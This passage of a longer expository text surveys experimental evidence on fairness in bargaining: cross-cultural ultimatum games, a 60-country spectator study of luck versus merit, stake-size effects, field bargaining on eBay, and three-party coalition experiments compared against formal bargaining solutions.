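Most of the experiments took place in rich countries, often with students. People elsewhere can have quite different ideas of an acceptable division. In nearly every society studied, some people offer a stranger more than pure self-interest would predict, and people usually accept more inequality when it rewards better work. Societies differ much more in how small a share people will accept and in whether they think luck can justify inequality.

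### The first ultimatum experiment

Many of these comparisons use the ultimatum game, where a responder either accepts the proposer's division or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. If both care only about their own money, the responder should take any positive amount, so the proposer should offer the smallest amount possible.

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, ran the first experiment of this kind, with sums of up to 10 Deutschmarks. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, report that the 21 proposers offered 37 per cent on average, and that 7 of them offered half. When they played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent and only 2 proposers offered half. Experience moved proposers a little closer to the selfish prediction, but responders still refused 5 of the 21 offers in the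 second week rather than accept whatever they could get.

Refusals matter even to a selfish proposer. If a proposer offers a share s of the money, and responders accept that share with probability p(s), the proposer earns on average

(1 − s) × p(s).

An equal split earns the proposer 50 per cent of the money if everyone accepts it. An offer of 30 per cent leaves the proposer with 70 per cent when it is accepted, but it earns more on average than the equal split only if more than 5/7 of responders (about 71 per cent) accept it. So the best offer for a selfish proposer depends on which offers responders in that society tend to refuse.

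### The same game in four cities

Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991), in *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, tested whether this varies between countries. Participants divided 1,000 tokens and played ten rounds, each with a new partner. Comparing countries is difficult because the language, the currency and the person running the session usually change along with the culture. The researchers dealt with these problems in several ways:

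- The experimenters from the other three cities also ran sessions in Pittsburgh, which helped to separate their personal influence from that of the country.
- Everyone bargained in tokens, so the numbers on the page were the same everywhere. In Pittsburgh, some sessions divided $10 and others $30, which showed whether moderate differences in purchasing power were likely to matter.
- Other participants in each city played a market game with similar instructions, in which nine buyers competed to make an offer to one seller. If a translation had changed how people understood the task, the markets might have differed too.

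The markets converged to the theoretical prediction in all four cities, with the seller getting almost everything. This is reassuring about the instructions, but competition between nine buyers could easily hide a small effect of language, because a buyer who bids low earns nothing, whatever connotations the words for "offer" and "accept" have.

The bargaining results did differ. Half was the most common offer everywhere in the first round. By the last round, it was still the most common in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, but the most common offer in Jerusalem had fallen to 40 per cent, and offers in Tokyo clustered at 40 and 45 per cent.

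Responders in Jerusalem and Tokyo received lower offers than those in Pittsburgh, but they did not refuse more often. Responders in the cities with lower offers were more willing to accept any given low offer. If proposers in Jerusalem had simply been tougher than those in Pittsburgh, and responders in both cities had had the same standards, there would have been more refusals in Jerusalem. Proposers and responders in each city therefore seem to have had similar expectations of what was acceptable, and these expectations differed between cities.

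These expectations could be a shared norm, or they could reflect how much people mind earning less than somebody else. In *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, Costa-Gomes and Zauner explained the main features of the same results with a model in which people care about each other's earnings and are uncertain about payoffs. On average, responders in all four countries put a negative value on the proposer's earnings. The acceptance rates are compatible with both explanations. Because first-round offers were so similar across countries, proposers may also have learned the local standard during the game by seeing which offers succeeded.

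### Foragers, herders and whale hunters

Students in four cities with universities and modern markets are still fairly similar to one another. In the 1990s, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich took the ultimatum game to the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon. Proposers offered 26 per cent of the stake on average, and responders refused only one of 21 offers. Henrich and other fieldworkers then ran the game in many more places, and *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported results from 15 small-scale societies.

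| Group | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 5% |
| Hadza in small camps, Tanzania | 27% | 28% |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 40% |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 27% |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51% | none |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 58% | none |

Average offers ranged from about a quarter to well over half, a much wider range than across the four cities. The selfish prediction failed in every society, but in different ways. The Machiguenga came closest to it because their responders accepted almost anything, but their proposers still offered much more than the minimum. The small Hadza camps had equally low offers and far more refusals, so their proposers and responders can't have shared a low standard, as those in Jerusalem apparently did.

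Some Au and Gnau responders refused offers of more than half. In both societies, accepting a large gift puts the recipient under an obligation, and responders may have expected the money to do the same. Neither selfishness nor a dislike of getting less than the other player can explain these refusals. The Lamalera hunt whales in large crews and have detailed rules for dividing the catch. Henrich and colleagues suggested that players brought habits like these into the game.

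"In Search of Homo Economicus" ranked societies by how much people rely on markets and how much they gain by cooperating outside the family. Average offers in the ultimatum game tended to be higher in societies that ranked higher on either measure, and the two measures together accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in average offers between societies. Age, sex and wealth did not explain the differences between individuals.

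The 68 per cent figure deserves some caution, because two explanatory factors can fit fifteen or so averages closely by luck, and the rankings depended on the fieldworkers' own judgement of societies they knew. Henrich and colleagues published a longer account in 2005, *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, alongside commentaries by other researchers. Critics pointed out that many samples were small and procedures differed between sites. In Lamalera, for instance, proposers made so few low offers that the researcher invented some to see how responders would react. Critics also doubted that an anonymous game with a stranger's money means the same thing to people who rarely deal anonymously with anyone.

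A second round of fieldwork addressed some of these objections. For *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues used standard procedures in 15 populations and set the stakes at about a day's local wage. They replaced the ranking of markets with a measure of how much of its calories a household bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. They also asked whether people belonged to a world religion, which in these places meant Islam or Christianity.

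Offers again rose with market integration and were higher among followers of a world religion. The estimates imply that ultimatum game offers are roughly 20 percentage points higher in a fully market-based society with a world religion than in a society with neither. People in larger communities were more willing to punish unequal offers. Henrich and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that markets and religions spread norms for treating strangers fairly.

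The better measurements still don't show whether markets make people fairer. People who already treat strangers fairly may find it easier to trade with them, and a road into a remote area can bring shops, missionaries and schools at the same time. *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations* (Lamba and Mace, 2011) reports large differences between 16 villages of a single Indian society, the Pahari Korwa, in a game about contributing to a common fund. If neighbouring villages with the same culture differ this much, a researcher who visits one or two villages may mistake a local difference for a cultural one. Henrich and colleagues disputed this in *Culture does account for variation in game behavior* (2012). Lamba and Mace's objection casts more doubt on the ranking of particular societies than on the link between markets and fairness, because purely local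 differences would normally make that link harder to detect rather than create it.

### What the ultimatum games have in common

*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) combines 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40 per cent of the sum, and responders refused 16 per cent of offers. Offers didn't differ significantly between regions of the world, but responders' behaviour did. With one exception, standard measures of national culture, such as individualism, couldn't explain these differences.

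In the four-city study, proposers differed as well. The meta-analysis may have missed such a difference because it compares experiments with different stakes, instructions and procedures, which makes a gap of five or ten percentage points between regions hard to detect. Roth and colleagues kept these conditions nearly constant across the four cities. In both studies, responders in different places refused different offers. This result matters more for acceptance, because a responder who refuses an offer gives up money.

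### Six dollars in sixty countries

A responder may refuse an offer out of anger or to avoid an obligation, but a spectator has neither reason. In 2018, economists at the Norwegian School of Economics added an experiment to a Gallup survey, asking spectators in much of the world to divide real money. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that the results appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* on 7 September 2026.

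According to the slides that Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Across the World*, presented while the work was in progress, about 65,800 people in 60 countries took part. The samples represented each country's population, with at least 1,000 people per country and more in China, India and Russia. Each spectator decided what to do about one pair of real workers from an online labour market. One worker had earned $6 and the other nothing, with the amounts adjusted for local prices. The spectator saw one of three situations:

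- Luck: a lottery had decided who got the $6. The spectator could leave the earnings at 6–0 or change them to 4.50–1.50 or 3–3.
- Merit: the more productive worker had received the $6. The options were the same.
- Luck with a cost: a lottery had decided, but half of any money taken from the winner disappeared. The options were 6–0, 3.60–1.20 and 2–2.

Almås and colleagues measured inequality as the difference between the two workers' earnings divided by their total earnings. For two people, this is equivalent to the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. It is 1 if one worker gets everything, 0 if both get the same and 0.5 for the option in between. The averages in the table are from the 2025 working paper, as reported in Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, and the order of countries is from the 2020 slides.

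| Situation | Average inequality | Countries that accepted least | Countries that accepted most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 0.366 | Norway, Canada, Netherlands | China, Vietnam, India |
| Luck with a cost | 0.417 | Norway, France, Netherlands | Vietnam, China, India |
| Merit | 0.678 | Bangladesh, Tanzania, Malawi | Vietnam, Estonia, China |

Merit raised the accepted inequality by 0.31, while losing half of the transferred money raised it by only 0.05. In the 2020 slides, the effect of merit was lower, at 0.26, but still about five times the effect of that loss.

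Countries differed most in their views on luck. In the slides, country averages ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.8 when a lottery decided the outcome, but only from about 0.6 to 0.9 when performance did. Canadians, Australians and the Portuguese distinguished most sharply between luck and merit, and Indians and the Chinese least sharply. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that spectators outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accepted more inequality due to luck but less due to merit than spectators in OECD countries.

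### Three views of fairness, and how to count them

The researchers used these choices to estimate the shares of egalitarians, libertarians and meritocrats in each country. These views are close to the three ideals in the Norwegian investment experiment, except that meritocrats, who accept inequality due to performance but not luck, replace liberal egalitarians. Each spectator saw only one situation, so the researchers couldn't infer a person's view from a single choice, but they could compare the groups. They took the share who equalised when inequality was due to merit as the share of egalitarians, the share who accepted inequality due to luck as the share of libertarians, and the remainder as the share of meritocrats. This assumes that nobody accepts inequality due to luck but rejects inequality due to merit.

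Il Sole 24 Ore puts the global shares at about 50 per cent meritocrats, 30 per cent egalitarians and just under 20 per cent libertarians. The libertarian share is too low to fit the averages in the table if libertarians include everyone who accepts some inequality due to luck. Each spectator who equalises counts as 0 and every other spectator counts as at most 1, so an average of 0.366 requires at least 37 per cent of spectators to leave some inequality. The newspaper may have counted as libertarians only those who left the winner with everything.

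The 2025 working paper by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, also called *Fairness Across the World*, reports that the meritocratic view is most common in the Western world, and that the egalitarian and libertarian views have substantial support in many countries. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway that even Norway is a meritocratic country, because Norwegians strongly reject inequality due to luck but reward good performance (*Which inequalities do people think are okay?*). An earlier experiment in Norway and the United States, described in the 2022 chapter, found similar shares of meritocrats in both countries, but many more egalitarians in the Norwegian sample and many more libertarians in the American one.

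Spectators may have other reasons for leaving the winner with $6. They may think the lottery unfair and still feel that it isn't their place to take money from a stranger. Tungodden also notes that people in some cultures don't believe in luck, because they think everything that happens has a meaning. To them, a lottery result might seem more deserved than the researchers intended.

A follow-up study suggests that at least one large difference holds beyond this experiment. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes how over 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to equalise the earnings of two children who had done the same task, and the Norwegians were far more inclined to do so. According to Tungodden, the adults in China accepted inequality due to luck between five-year-olds almost as readily as between adults, while acceptance in Norway was close to zero.

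People in more unequal countries and regions also left more inequality in the experiment. People may vote for the distribution they think is fair, or they may come to see what they are used to as fair, as the Michigan students may have done after forty rounds of bargaining. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Two societies with the same principle may still disagree about an actual division because they disagree about the facts. Meritocrats will defend the incomes of the rich if they think the rich worked harder, but not if they think the rich were lucky. The spectators knew why one worker had earned more, but citizens have to guess. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Global evidence on the selfish rich inequality hypothesis*, found that people see inequality as more unfair where they attribute the fortunes of the rich to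 selfish behaviour, and that many countries are deeply divided over whether selfishness explains those fortunes.

### What this can tell us about the formal solutions

Very little of this evidence tests the bargaining solutions directly. In an ultimatum game, both players get nothing if the offer is rejected, so the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, equal-gains, equal-division and deal-me-out solutions all give an equal split. Offers of 26 per cent among the Machiguenga and 58 per cent in Lamalera both differ from that split, so they are not evidence that one society prefers Nash and another prefers equal division.

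The spectator experiment contains a better test, although the researchers didn't design it as one. When half of the transferred money disappears, the solutions select different options. Suppose both fallbacks are zero, and each worker's best outcome is what they would get if the other got nothing.

| Solution | Luck, no cost | Luck with a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 3–3 | 3.60–1.20 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3–3 | 3.60–1.20 |
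| Equal gains, equal division, deal-me-out | 3–3 | 2–2 |
| Utilitarian | any option | 6–0 |

The Nash solution is the middle option, though only narrowly, because the products of the payoffs with a cost are 0, 4.32 and 4. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also the middle option, because it gives the workers 60 and 40 per cent of their best outcomes, which is closer to equal fractions than the 33 and 67 per cent they get from 2–2.

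The cost halves the value of each dollar to one worker. If every spectator followed Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky, it would raise average inequality from 0 to 0.5. The actual rise was 0.05, which would result from a net shift of one spectator in ten from the equal option to the middle one. Most spectators apparently didn't let the cost change the division much, which agrees with the evidence against scale invariance from Paris and Tokyo, where results were similar. But the averages don't show who chose which option. Many spectators also left the division at 6–0 even without a cost, which the solutions in these three rows can't explain because they all predict an equal split in that case.

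The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions could explain the result if the fallback were the original earnings. With a fallback of 6–0, any transfer would leave the winner worse off, so both solutions would leave the money alone. On this reading, people in the two countries disagree about where bargaining should start. Norwegians mostly treat a lottery win as if nobody owned the money yet, while many people in China treat it as the winner's property.

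## Do the findings hold for large sums and outside the laboratory?

Spectators in the 60-country survey divided $6, and bargainers in the earlier experiments usually had less than $20 at stake in a game. Many of those bargainers were students, and they knew that researchers would see what they did. The small sums and the observation could make people look fairer than they are, because being fair costs them little and they would be embarrassed to look greedy. When experimenters raise the sums in ultimatum games, offers hardly change in most studies, but responders refuse low offers less often. Outside the laboratory, buyers and sellers like to meet halfway between their last two offers, which usually doesn't divide their gains equally.

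### What should a larger sum change?

If an experimenter multiplies every payoff and fallback by 100, and utility is proportional to money, all six formal solutions give the same percentages as before. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, connect this prediction with scale invariance, but equal gains and equal division also predict it, because both parties' units change together. Experiments with larger sums therefore can't show which solution is right, though they can show whether people still care about fairness when it becomes expensive.

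In an ultimatum game, a responder who refuses 20 per cent of £10 gives up £2, and one who refuses 20 per cent of £10,000 gives up £2,000. If people are less willing to insist on fairness when it costs them more money, refusals should become rarer as the sum grows. The effect on offers is harder to predict, because a larger sum makes a generous offer more expensive but also means the proposer loses more if a low offer is refused. Karagözoğlu and Urhan suggest that these two effects may partly cancel out, which could explain why results differ between studies.

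### Sixty hours' wages in Slovakia

In *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, Slonim and Roth (1998) had 82 pairs divide 60, 300 or 1,500 Slovak crowns. The largest sum was worth about 62 hours of work at the average wage. Everyone played ten rounds in the same role, with a new anonymous partner each time.

The last column of the table, calculated from the refusal rates, shows the average share of the money that a proposer earned by offering about 37 per cent, counting refusals as zero.

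| Sum | Hours' wages | Refusals of offers below half | Refusals of offers from 35 to 39.5% | Proposer's average earnings from such an offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 crowns | 2.5 | 26% | 11 of 27 | 37% |
| 300 crowns | 12.5 | 16% | 3 of 31 | 57% |
| 1,500 crowns | 62.5 | 14% | 0 of 13 | 63% |

Responders almost never refused an equal split, so it earned the proposer about 50 per cent of the sum at every stake level. With 60 crowns at stake, a selfish proposer did better by offering half than by offering 37 per cent. With 1,500 crowns, the lower offer earned more, though this result is based on only 13 such offers.

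Proposers were slow to take advantage of this. In the first round, offers averaged 45, 46 and 42 per cent of the smallest, middle and largest sums, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Over the ten rounds, proposers who had started at 35 per cent or more lowered their offers in the games with the two larger sums but not in the game with the smallest. At 1,500 crowns, however, a few proposers who had started below 35 per cent raised their offers, so the average fell only a little. Each proposer saw only the results of their own games, which made it hard to learn what other responders would accept.

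Responders still refused some offers when the sums were larger. In the largest game, three of the 22 responders who received a 40 per cent offer refused one, each giving up 600 crowns, or about 25 hours' wages. Responders also refused 9 of the 16 offers between 20 and 24.5 per cent.

### Why refusals are hard to measure

Several earlier experiments had found no effect of larger sums on refusals, and the first round in Slovakia would have led to the same conclusion. Responders in that round refused 3 of 14 offers below half with the smallest sum, 1 of 20 with the middle sum and 4 of 15 with the largest.

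The difficulty is that most proposers make offers that almost everybody accepts. In Slovakia, more than three quarters of all offers were at least 40 per cent. Slonim and Roth fitted a statistical model to all ten rounds and used it to estimate how often responders would refuse particular offers:

| Offer | Refusals with 60 crowns | Refusals with 1,500 crowns |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
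| 25% | 77.8% | 33.4% |
| 5% | 99.2% | 94.4% |

The size of the sum matters most for offers of around a quarter of it, which proposers seldom make. To check whether one round could reveal the effect, Slonim and Roth simulated 500 experiments in which responders behaved as the model describes. The difference between the smallest and largest sums was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in fewer than one in twenty simulations using only first-round data, but in every simulation using all ten rounds. The earlier null results are therefore weak evidence that responders ignore the amount at stake.

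### Three months' spending in Indonesia

Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, tested larger sums with students at Gadjah Mada University in Yogyakarta. All the students first played in pairs for 5,000 rupiah, about $2.50. They then changed partners and played once more, either for the same sum or for a larger one they hadn't known about beforehand. The largest sum, 200,000 rupiah, was about three times the average participant's monthly spending.

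| Sum in the second round | Pairs | Average offer | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 rupiah | 29 | 40% | 69% |
| 40,000 rupiah | 35 | 45% | 91% |
| 200,000 rupiah | 37 | 42% | 90% |

Offers didn't differ significantly between the three groups. The acceptance rates look very different, but this may be partly because some responders in the larger games received better offers. When Cameron compared offers of the same size, responders playing for 200,000 rupiah were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept than those still playing for 5,000.

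The 1999 result is fragile because it is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only in a one-sided test, and a joint test of all three groups shows no significant difference. Cameron's 1995 working paper, an earlier version of the study, concluded that responders were just as willing to refuse when the sums were large. The 1999 result is more convincing alongside the Slovak one than on its own.

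Raising the sum also made low offers rarer, so there were fewer responses to them to study. The number of offers below 20 per cent fell from nine to three in the group that moved up to 200,000 rupiah, and from five to none in the group that moved up to 40,000. Some responders who would have accepted 10 per cent of a large sum may therefore never have received such an offer.

Asking people to imagine a large sum is a poor substitute for paying them. Cameron had another 40 pairs play for an imaginary 200,000 rupiah, equal to three months' spending, and responders accepted only 55 per cent of offers, although the offers were similar to those in the real game. People can more easily refuse an offer out of pride when they lose no real money by doing so.

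### A year's income in India

Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, noted that only 5 of the 178 offers in Cameron's experiment had been below 10 per cent, so they worded their instructions to encourage low offers. Their participants lived in eight villages in Meghalaya, in north-east India, and played for sums between 20 and 20,000 rupees. The smallest sum was worth about an hour and a half of work and the largest about 1,600 hours. The median offer was 20 per cent, far lower than in Slovakia or Indonesia.

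*On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a summary of the experiment, reports that responders refused only 1 of 24 offers when the sum was largest, about a year's income. When it was 2,000 rupees, about a month's income, they refused more than a quarter. A responder who refuses a 20 per cent offer gives up the earnings from about 32 hours' work at the 2,000-rupee level and 320 hours' work at the highest. Twenty-four games are too few to measure the refusal rate precisely, and the true figure could be as high as about 21 per cent. Even so, the result makes it hard to believe that villagers refused offers as readily when a year's income was at stake as when a month's was.

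The percentage offered also fell as the sums rose, unlike in Indonesia. The instructions were meant to produce low offers, so they may have removed some of the embarrassment or fear of refusal that keeps offers up elsewhere. The experiment is therefore a good test of what people will accept at high stakes, but a poor guide to what they would offer without encouragement.

### Pooling the experiments

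Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants. They looked only at offers, and left out imaginary sums and money that participants had earned. On average, people offered a smaller share of larger sums, by 0.02 standard deviations in ultimatum games and 0.14 in dictator games. If offers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that is a fall of less than half a point in ultimatum games and about three points in dictator games.

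Proposers' fear of refusal in ultimatum games could explain the difference between the games. Dictators cannot be refused, so only the higher cost of generosity affects them. The fall in dictator games was also larger when the gap between the small and large sums was wider, while in ultimatum games the gap made little difference. Larger sums may therefore make ultimatum proposers both less generous and more cautious, which would explain an average effect near zero.

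People still give away part of a large sum even when the recipient can't refuse the offer. In *Hyper altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, participants decided what fraction of a lottery prize they would give to charity before they knew whether they had won. The fraction fell as the prize rose from €5 to €100 and then €1,000, but they still gave about 20 per cent of the €1,000, which was roughly a month's salary for people their age. Promising part of a prize one will probably never win may be easier than handing over money one already has, so this figure probably overstates how much people would give from money in hand.

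### Halfway between two offers

Laboratory bargainers usually know how much there is to divide, but in a typical sale the buyer doesn't know the lowest price the seller would accept, and the seller doesn't know the most the buyer would pay. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of bargaining in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, using more than 25 million eBay listings where buyers could offer less than the posted price. About a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement. In the rest, people tended to make and accept offers halfway between the two most recent ones. Buyers and sellers with better alternatives got better prices, which is consistent with the Nash solution and the laboratory experiments.

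Meeting halfway divides the distance between two offers equally, but not necessarily the gains from the sale. Suppose a seller would accept £60 for a camera and a buyer would pay up to £90. The total gain is £30, and the equal-gains price of £75 gives each of them £15. If the seller asks for £100 and the buyer offers £40, halfway is £70, which gives the buyer £20 and the seller £10. If the buyer offers £64 instead, halfway is £82, which gives the buyer £8 and the seller £22.

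In general, let v be the most the buyer would pay and c the least the seller would accept. If the buyer offers b and the seller asks for s, the two prices are

halfway price = (b + s)/2

equal-gains price = (v + c)/2

They are the same only when both parties have exaggerated by the same amount (v − b = s − c). Neither can check this, because each knows only their own limit. The rule also rewards whoever opens with a more extreme offer, provided the other side doesn't walk away.

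The pattern extends beyond eBay and cheap goods. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, found it in seven settings, including housing, injury insurance claims, rickshaw fares and international tariffs. It resembles the equal ticket splits in the lottery games, where players also divided the only quantity they could both see. Buyers and sellers may settle halfway because they think it is fair or because the midpoint of two offers is an obvious focal point, and sales records can't show which.

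### Students under observation

The best-known criticism of laboratory evidence on fairness comes from Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* They assume that people want money but also want to behave morally, and that the moral motive has more influence when others are watching and less when a lot of money is at stake. Laboratories combine close observation with small sums, so they should make people look fairer than they are. According to Karagözoğlu and Urhan, Levitt and List accept that small-stakes experiments help to explain everyday transactions, but think researchers also need to test whether larger sums change behaviour.

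In 2006, List published evidence from a market for sports cards. When dealers knew they were in an experiment, they gave better cards to buyers who offered more than they had to. On the trading floor, where dealers didn't know that anyone was studying them, those from out of town hardly did so. They were unlikely to see the same customers again, so they had little reason to protect a reputation.

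Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, replied that people are often observed outside the laboratory too, and that experimenters can vary the observation, the sums and the participants to measure their effects. The worry about students also seems exaggerated. Falk, Meier and Zehnder (2013), in *Do Lab Experiments Misrepresent Social Preferences?*, found that students who gave more to charity were no more likely to sign up for experiments, and that the general public returned at least as much money in a trust game as students.

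The sports-card evidence applies more directly to voluntary generosity than to bargaining. A dealer loses nothing by handing over a poor card if the customer never returns, but a bargainer who demands too much may end up with no deal, whether or not a researcher is watching. The effect of being observed therefore casts more doubt on conclusions from dictator games than on the finding that pairs settle on equal splits.

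### Which results depend on the size of the sum?

Large sums are least likely to change the results where an equal split gives everyone at least their fallback and wastes no money. They are more likely to change the results from Paris and Tokyo in which people accepted less than their fallback. In round 3, a Parisian with a fallback of €1.20 who agreed to an equal split gave up 20 cents. The same proportion of a £30,000 salary is £5,000, and it would be surprising if 44 per cent of pairs still agreed on equality when it meant losing that much. The weaker party should also find it harder to hold out for equality, judging by how refusals fell as the sums rose in Slovakia and India.

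Few experiments have directly tested whether the findings hold for large sums or outside the laboratory. Karagözoğlu and Urhan found too few studies outside ultimatum games to draw firm conclusions. An ultimatum game in which both players get nothing if they disagree can't show how people weigh equality against a good fallback.

The finding that people respond only weakly to fallbacks worth less than half the money may hold up better for large sums, at least when both sides make demands at the same time. In the earlier example, with £10 to divide and fallbacks of £4 and £2, even a selfish player should demand an equal share if the other is likely enough to do the same. Multiplying all the sums by 1,000 doesn't change how likely the other's equal demand has to be for a player who cares only about average earnings. It makes demanding an equal share more attractive to a player who dislikes large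 risks, because a failed demand for £6,000 would leave the player with the £4,000 fallback £1,000 worse off than an equal split.

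## What happens when three or more parties bargain?

In nearly all the experiments so far, two people bargained and either of them could block an agreement. In a larger group, some people may be able to agree without the others. Equal division is still very common when a group earns much more by including everyone. But when two out of three people can decide for the whole group, they often split the money equally between themselves and leave the third with nothing.

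### Majority and unanimity

Suppose A, B and C can divide £90 if all three agree, and otherwise get nothing. The Nash solution maximises the product of three gains instead of two, and gives them £30 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions also give them £30 each.

If two votes are enough, A and B can take £45 each and leave C out. But C can then offer A £50 and keep £40, which leaves both A and C better off. B can respond with a better offer to A or C, and so on. No division is safe from this, because in any division of £90 at least one pair has £60 or less between them and could take the whole £90. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by itself, and in this example it is empty.

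Baron and Ferejohn's 1989 model of bargaining in a legislature adds a procedure to get a definite prediction. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and everybody votes on it. If a majority accepts, the bargaining ends. Otherwise a proposer is again chosen at random, sometimes after the money has shrunk. The standard solution assumes that members ignore what happened in earlier rounds and that proposers choose their partners at random.

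Before chance picks a proposer, A, B and C are in the same position, so each can expect £30 on average. If the money doesn't shrink between rounds, a member who helps to vote down a proposal can expect £30 from the next round. The proposer needs only one other vote, so they give one member £30, keep £60 and leave the third with nothing. Each member is equally likely to get £60, £30 or nothing, which is consistent with the initial expectation of £30.

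If the money shrinks by a tenth after each refusal, refusing is worth only £27. Under unanimity, the proposer must pay both other parties. The table lists the proposer's payoff first.

| Votes needed | Money doesn't shrink | Money shrinks by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 60, 30, 0 | 63, 27, 0 |
| All three | 30, 30, 30 | 36, 27, 27 |

For a group with an odd number of members n, let δ be the fraction of the money that survives a refusal. Under majority rule, the proposer pays a share δ/n to each of (n − 1)/2 members and keeps

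1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n).

The prediction that the proposer keeps £60 assumes that a partner will settle for £30. If the money doesn't shrink, a partner who turns down £30 loses nothing on average, so even slight resentment of the proposer's £60 would be enough reason to refuse. But refusing is risky, because one time in three the next agreement will leave the partner with nothing.

### Exclusion in the laboratory

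*Sharing with the Powerless Third* (Schwaninger, 2021) summarises the experiments on majority bargaining. Groups generally divided the money more equally than the theory predicts for selfish people, as in a 2003 experiment by Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer. After a few rounds, though, many agreements gave nothing to anyone outside the coalition, as Miller and Vanberg (2013) and Agranov and Tergiman (2014) observed.

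People can exclude somebody and still treat their partners as equals. In Tremewan and Vanberg's *The dynamics of coalition formation* (2015), groups of three bargained in real time over payments that arrived at regular intervals, as long as a majority agreed on how to divide them. The most common agreement was an equal split between two players. In the £90 example, each would get £45, which is £15 less than Baron and Ferejohn's proposer gets. The comparison is rough because anyone in this experiment could make a proposal at any time.

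Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2025), in *Equal division among the few*, studied a three-person game with an empty core. More than 86 per cent of the coalitions that formed had two members. Some players proposed three-person coalitions in the early rounds, but others often rejected these proposals. Equal splits within the coalition became much more common as players gained experience, but experience didn't help the player left out.

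Communication seems to make majorities less fair. Schwaninger reports that Agranov and Tergiman found fewer fair offers when members could communicate, and that Baranski and Kagel found the same in 2015. One possible reason is that members who fear being left out can use messages to offer their votes for a smaller share.

Most experiments change only one or two features of the game, so it is hard to tell from any one experiment what determines the proposer's advantage. *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2022) therefore pools the data from all majority-rule experiments on the Baron–Ferejohn model up to 2018. It estimates how group size, money that shrinks after each failed vote, unequal votes and communication separately affect players' shares and delay.

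### When does power raise a person's share?

Outside legislatures, a coalition often gets only what its own members can produce. For example, an inventor might earn more with two investors than with one. Lu and Stancsics (2024), in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, tested this situation with students in Zurich. Three players could earn 100 points together. One of them, A, could also earn Y points with either of the others, but nobody could earn anything without A. They bargained by chat for five minutes, and any player outside the final coalition got nothing.

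Lu and Stancsics compared the agreements with two solutions for games with coalitions. The Shapley value gives each player the average amount they add to the group's earnings across every order in which the players could join. The nucleolus is the division that makes the smallest surplus of any coalition as large as possible, where a coalition's surplus is what its members receive minus what they could earn together without the other players.

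When Y is 90, A adds nothing by joining first, 90 by joining second and 100 by joining last. The Shapley value averages these contributions, treating each position as equally likely, and gives A 63.3 points and the others 18.3 each. The nucleolus gives A 90 and the others 5 each. A and one partner then receive 95, which is 5 more than they could earn as a pair, and the other player receives 5 more than they could earn alone. Moving points to or from A would reduce one of these surpluses.

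| Y, what A can earn with one partner | A's share under the Shapley value | A's share under the nucleolus | A's actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 34.2 |
| 30 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 34.9 |
| 90 | 63.3 | 90 | 40.7 |

A's average share hardly changed between the first two versions, then rose by about 6 points in the third. With Y at 30, a threat by A to leave somebody out is empty, because A and one partner receive about 67 points between them under an equal split and would have only 30 if they left. With Y at 90, they would have about 23 points more to share if they left. Deal-me-out likewise ignores empty threats when two people bargain.

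Lu and Stancsics conclude that the nucleolus predicts the pattern better than the Shapley value, although both greatly overestimate A's share when Y is 90. The experiment can't show how large Y must be before power starts to matter. The nucleolus gives A more than a third once Y exceeds 33.3, but a pair could gain by abandoning an equal split only once Y exceeds 66.7. A version with Y at 50 would have helped to show which threshold matters.

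Equal or nearly equal splits were the most common outcome even when Y was 90. A received more than half the points only by excluding one of the others, which wasted at least 10 points. Some players proposed divisions that gave A a large share and still included everyone, but no group accepted one. In several rounds the two weaker players competed to offer A a better deal. Many of the two-person agreements came in the last few seconds, when the excluded player had little time to reply. A's power therefore depended on the weaker players bidding against each other, which many of them never did.

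Students knew that doing better in a slider task made them more likely to become A. Having partly earned the role might have strengthened A's claim, but most groups evidently still chose equality.

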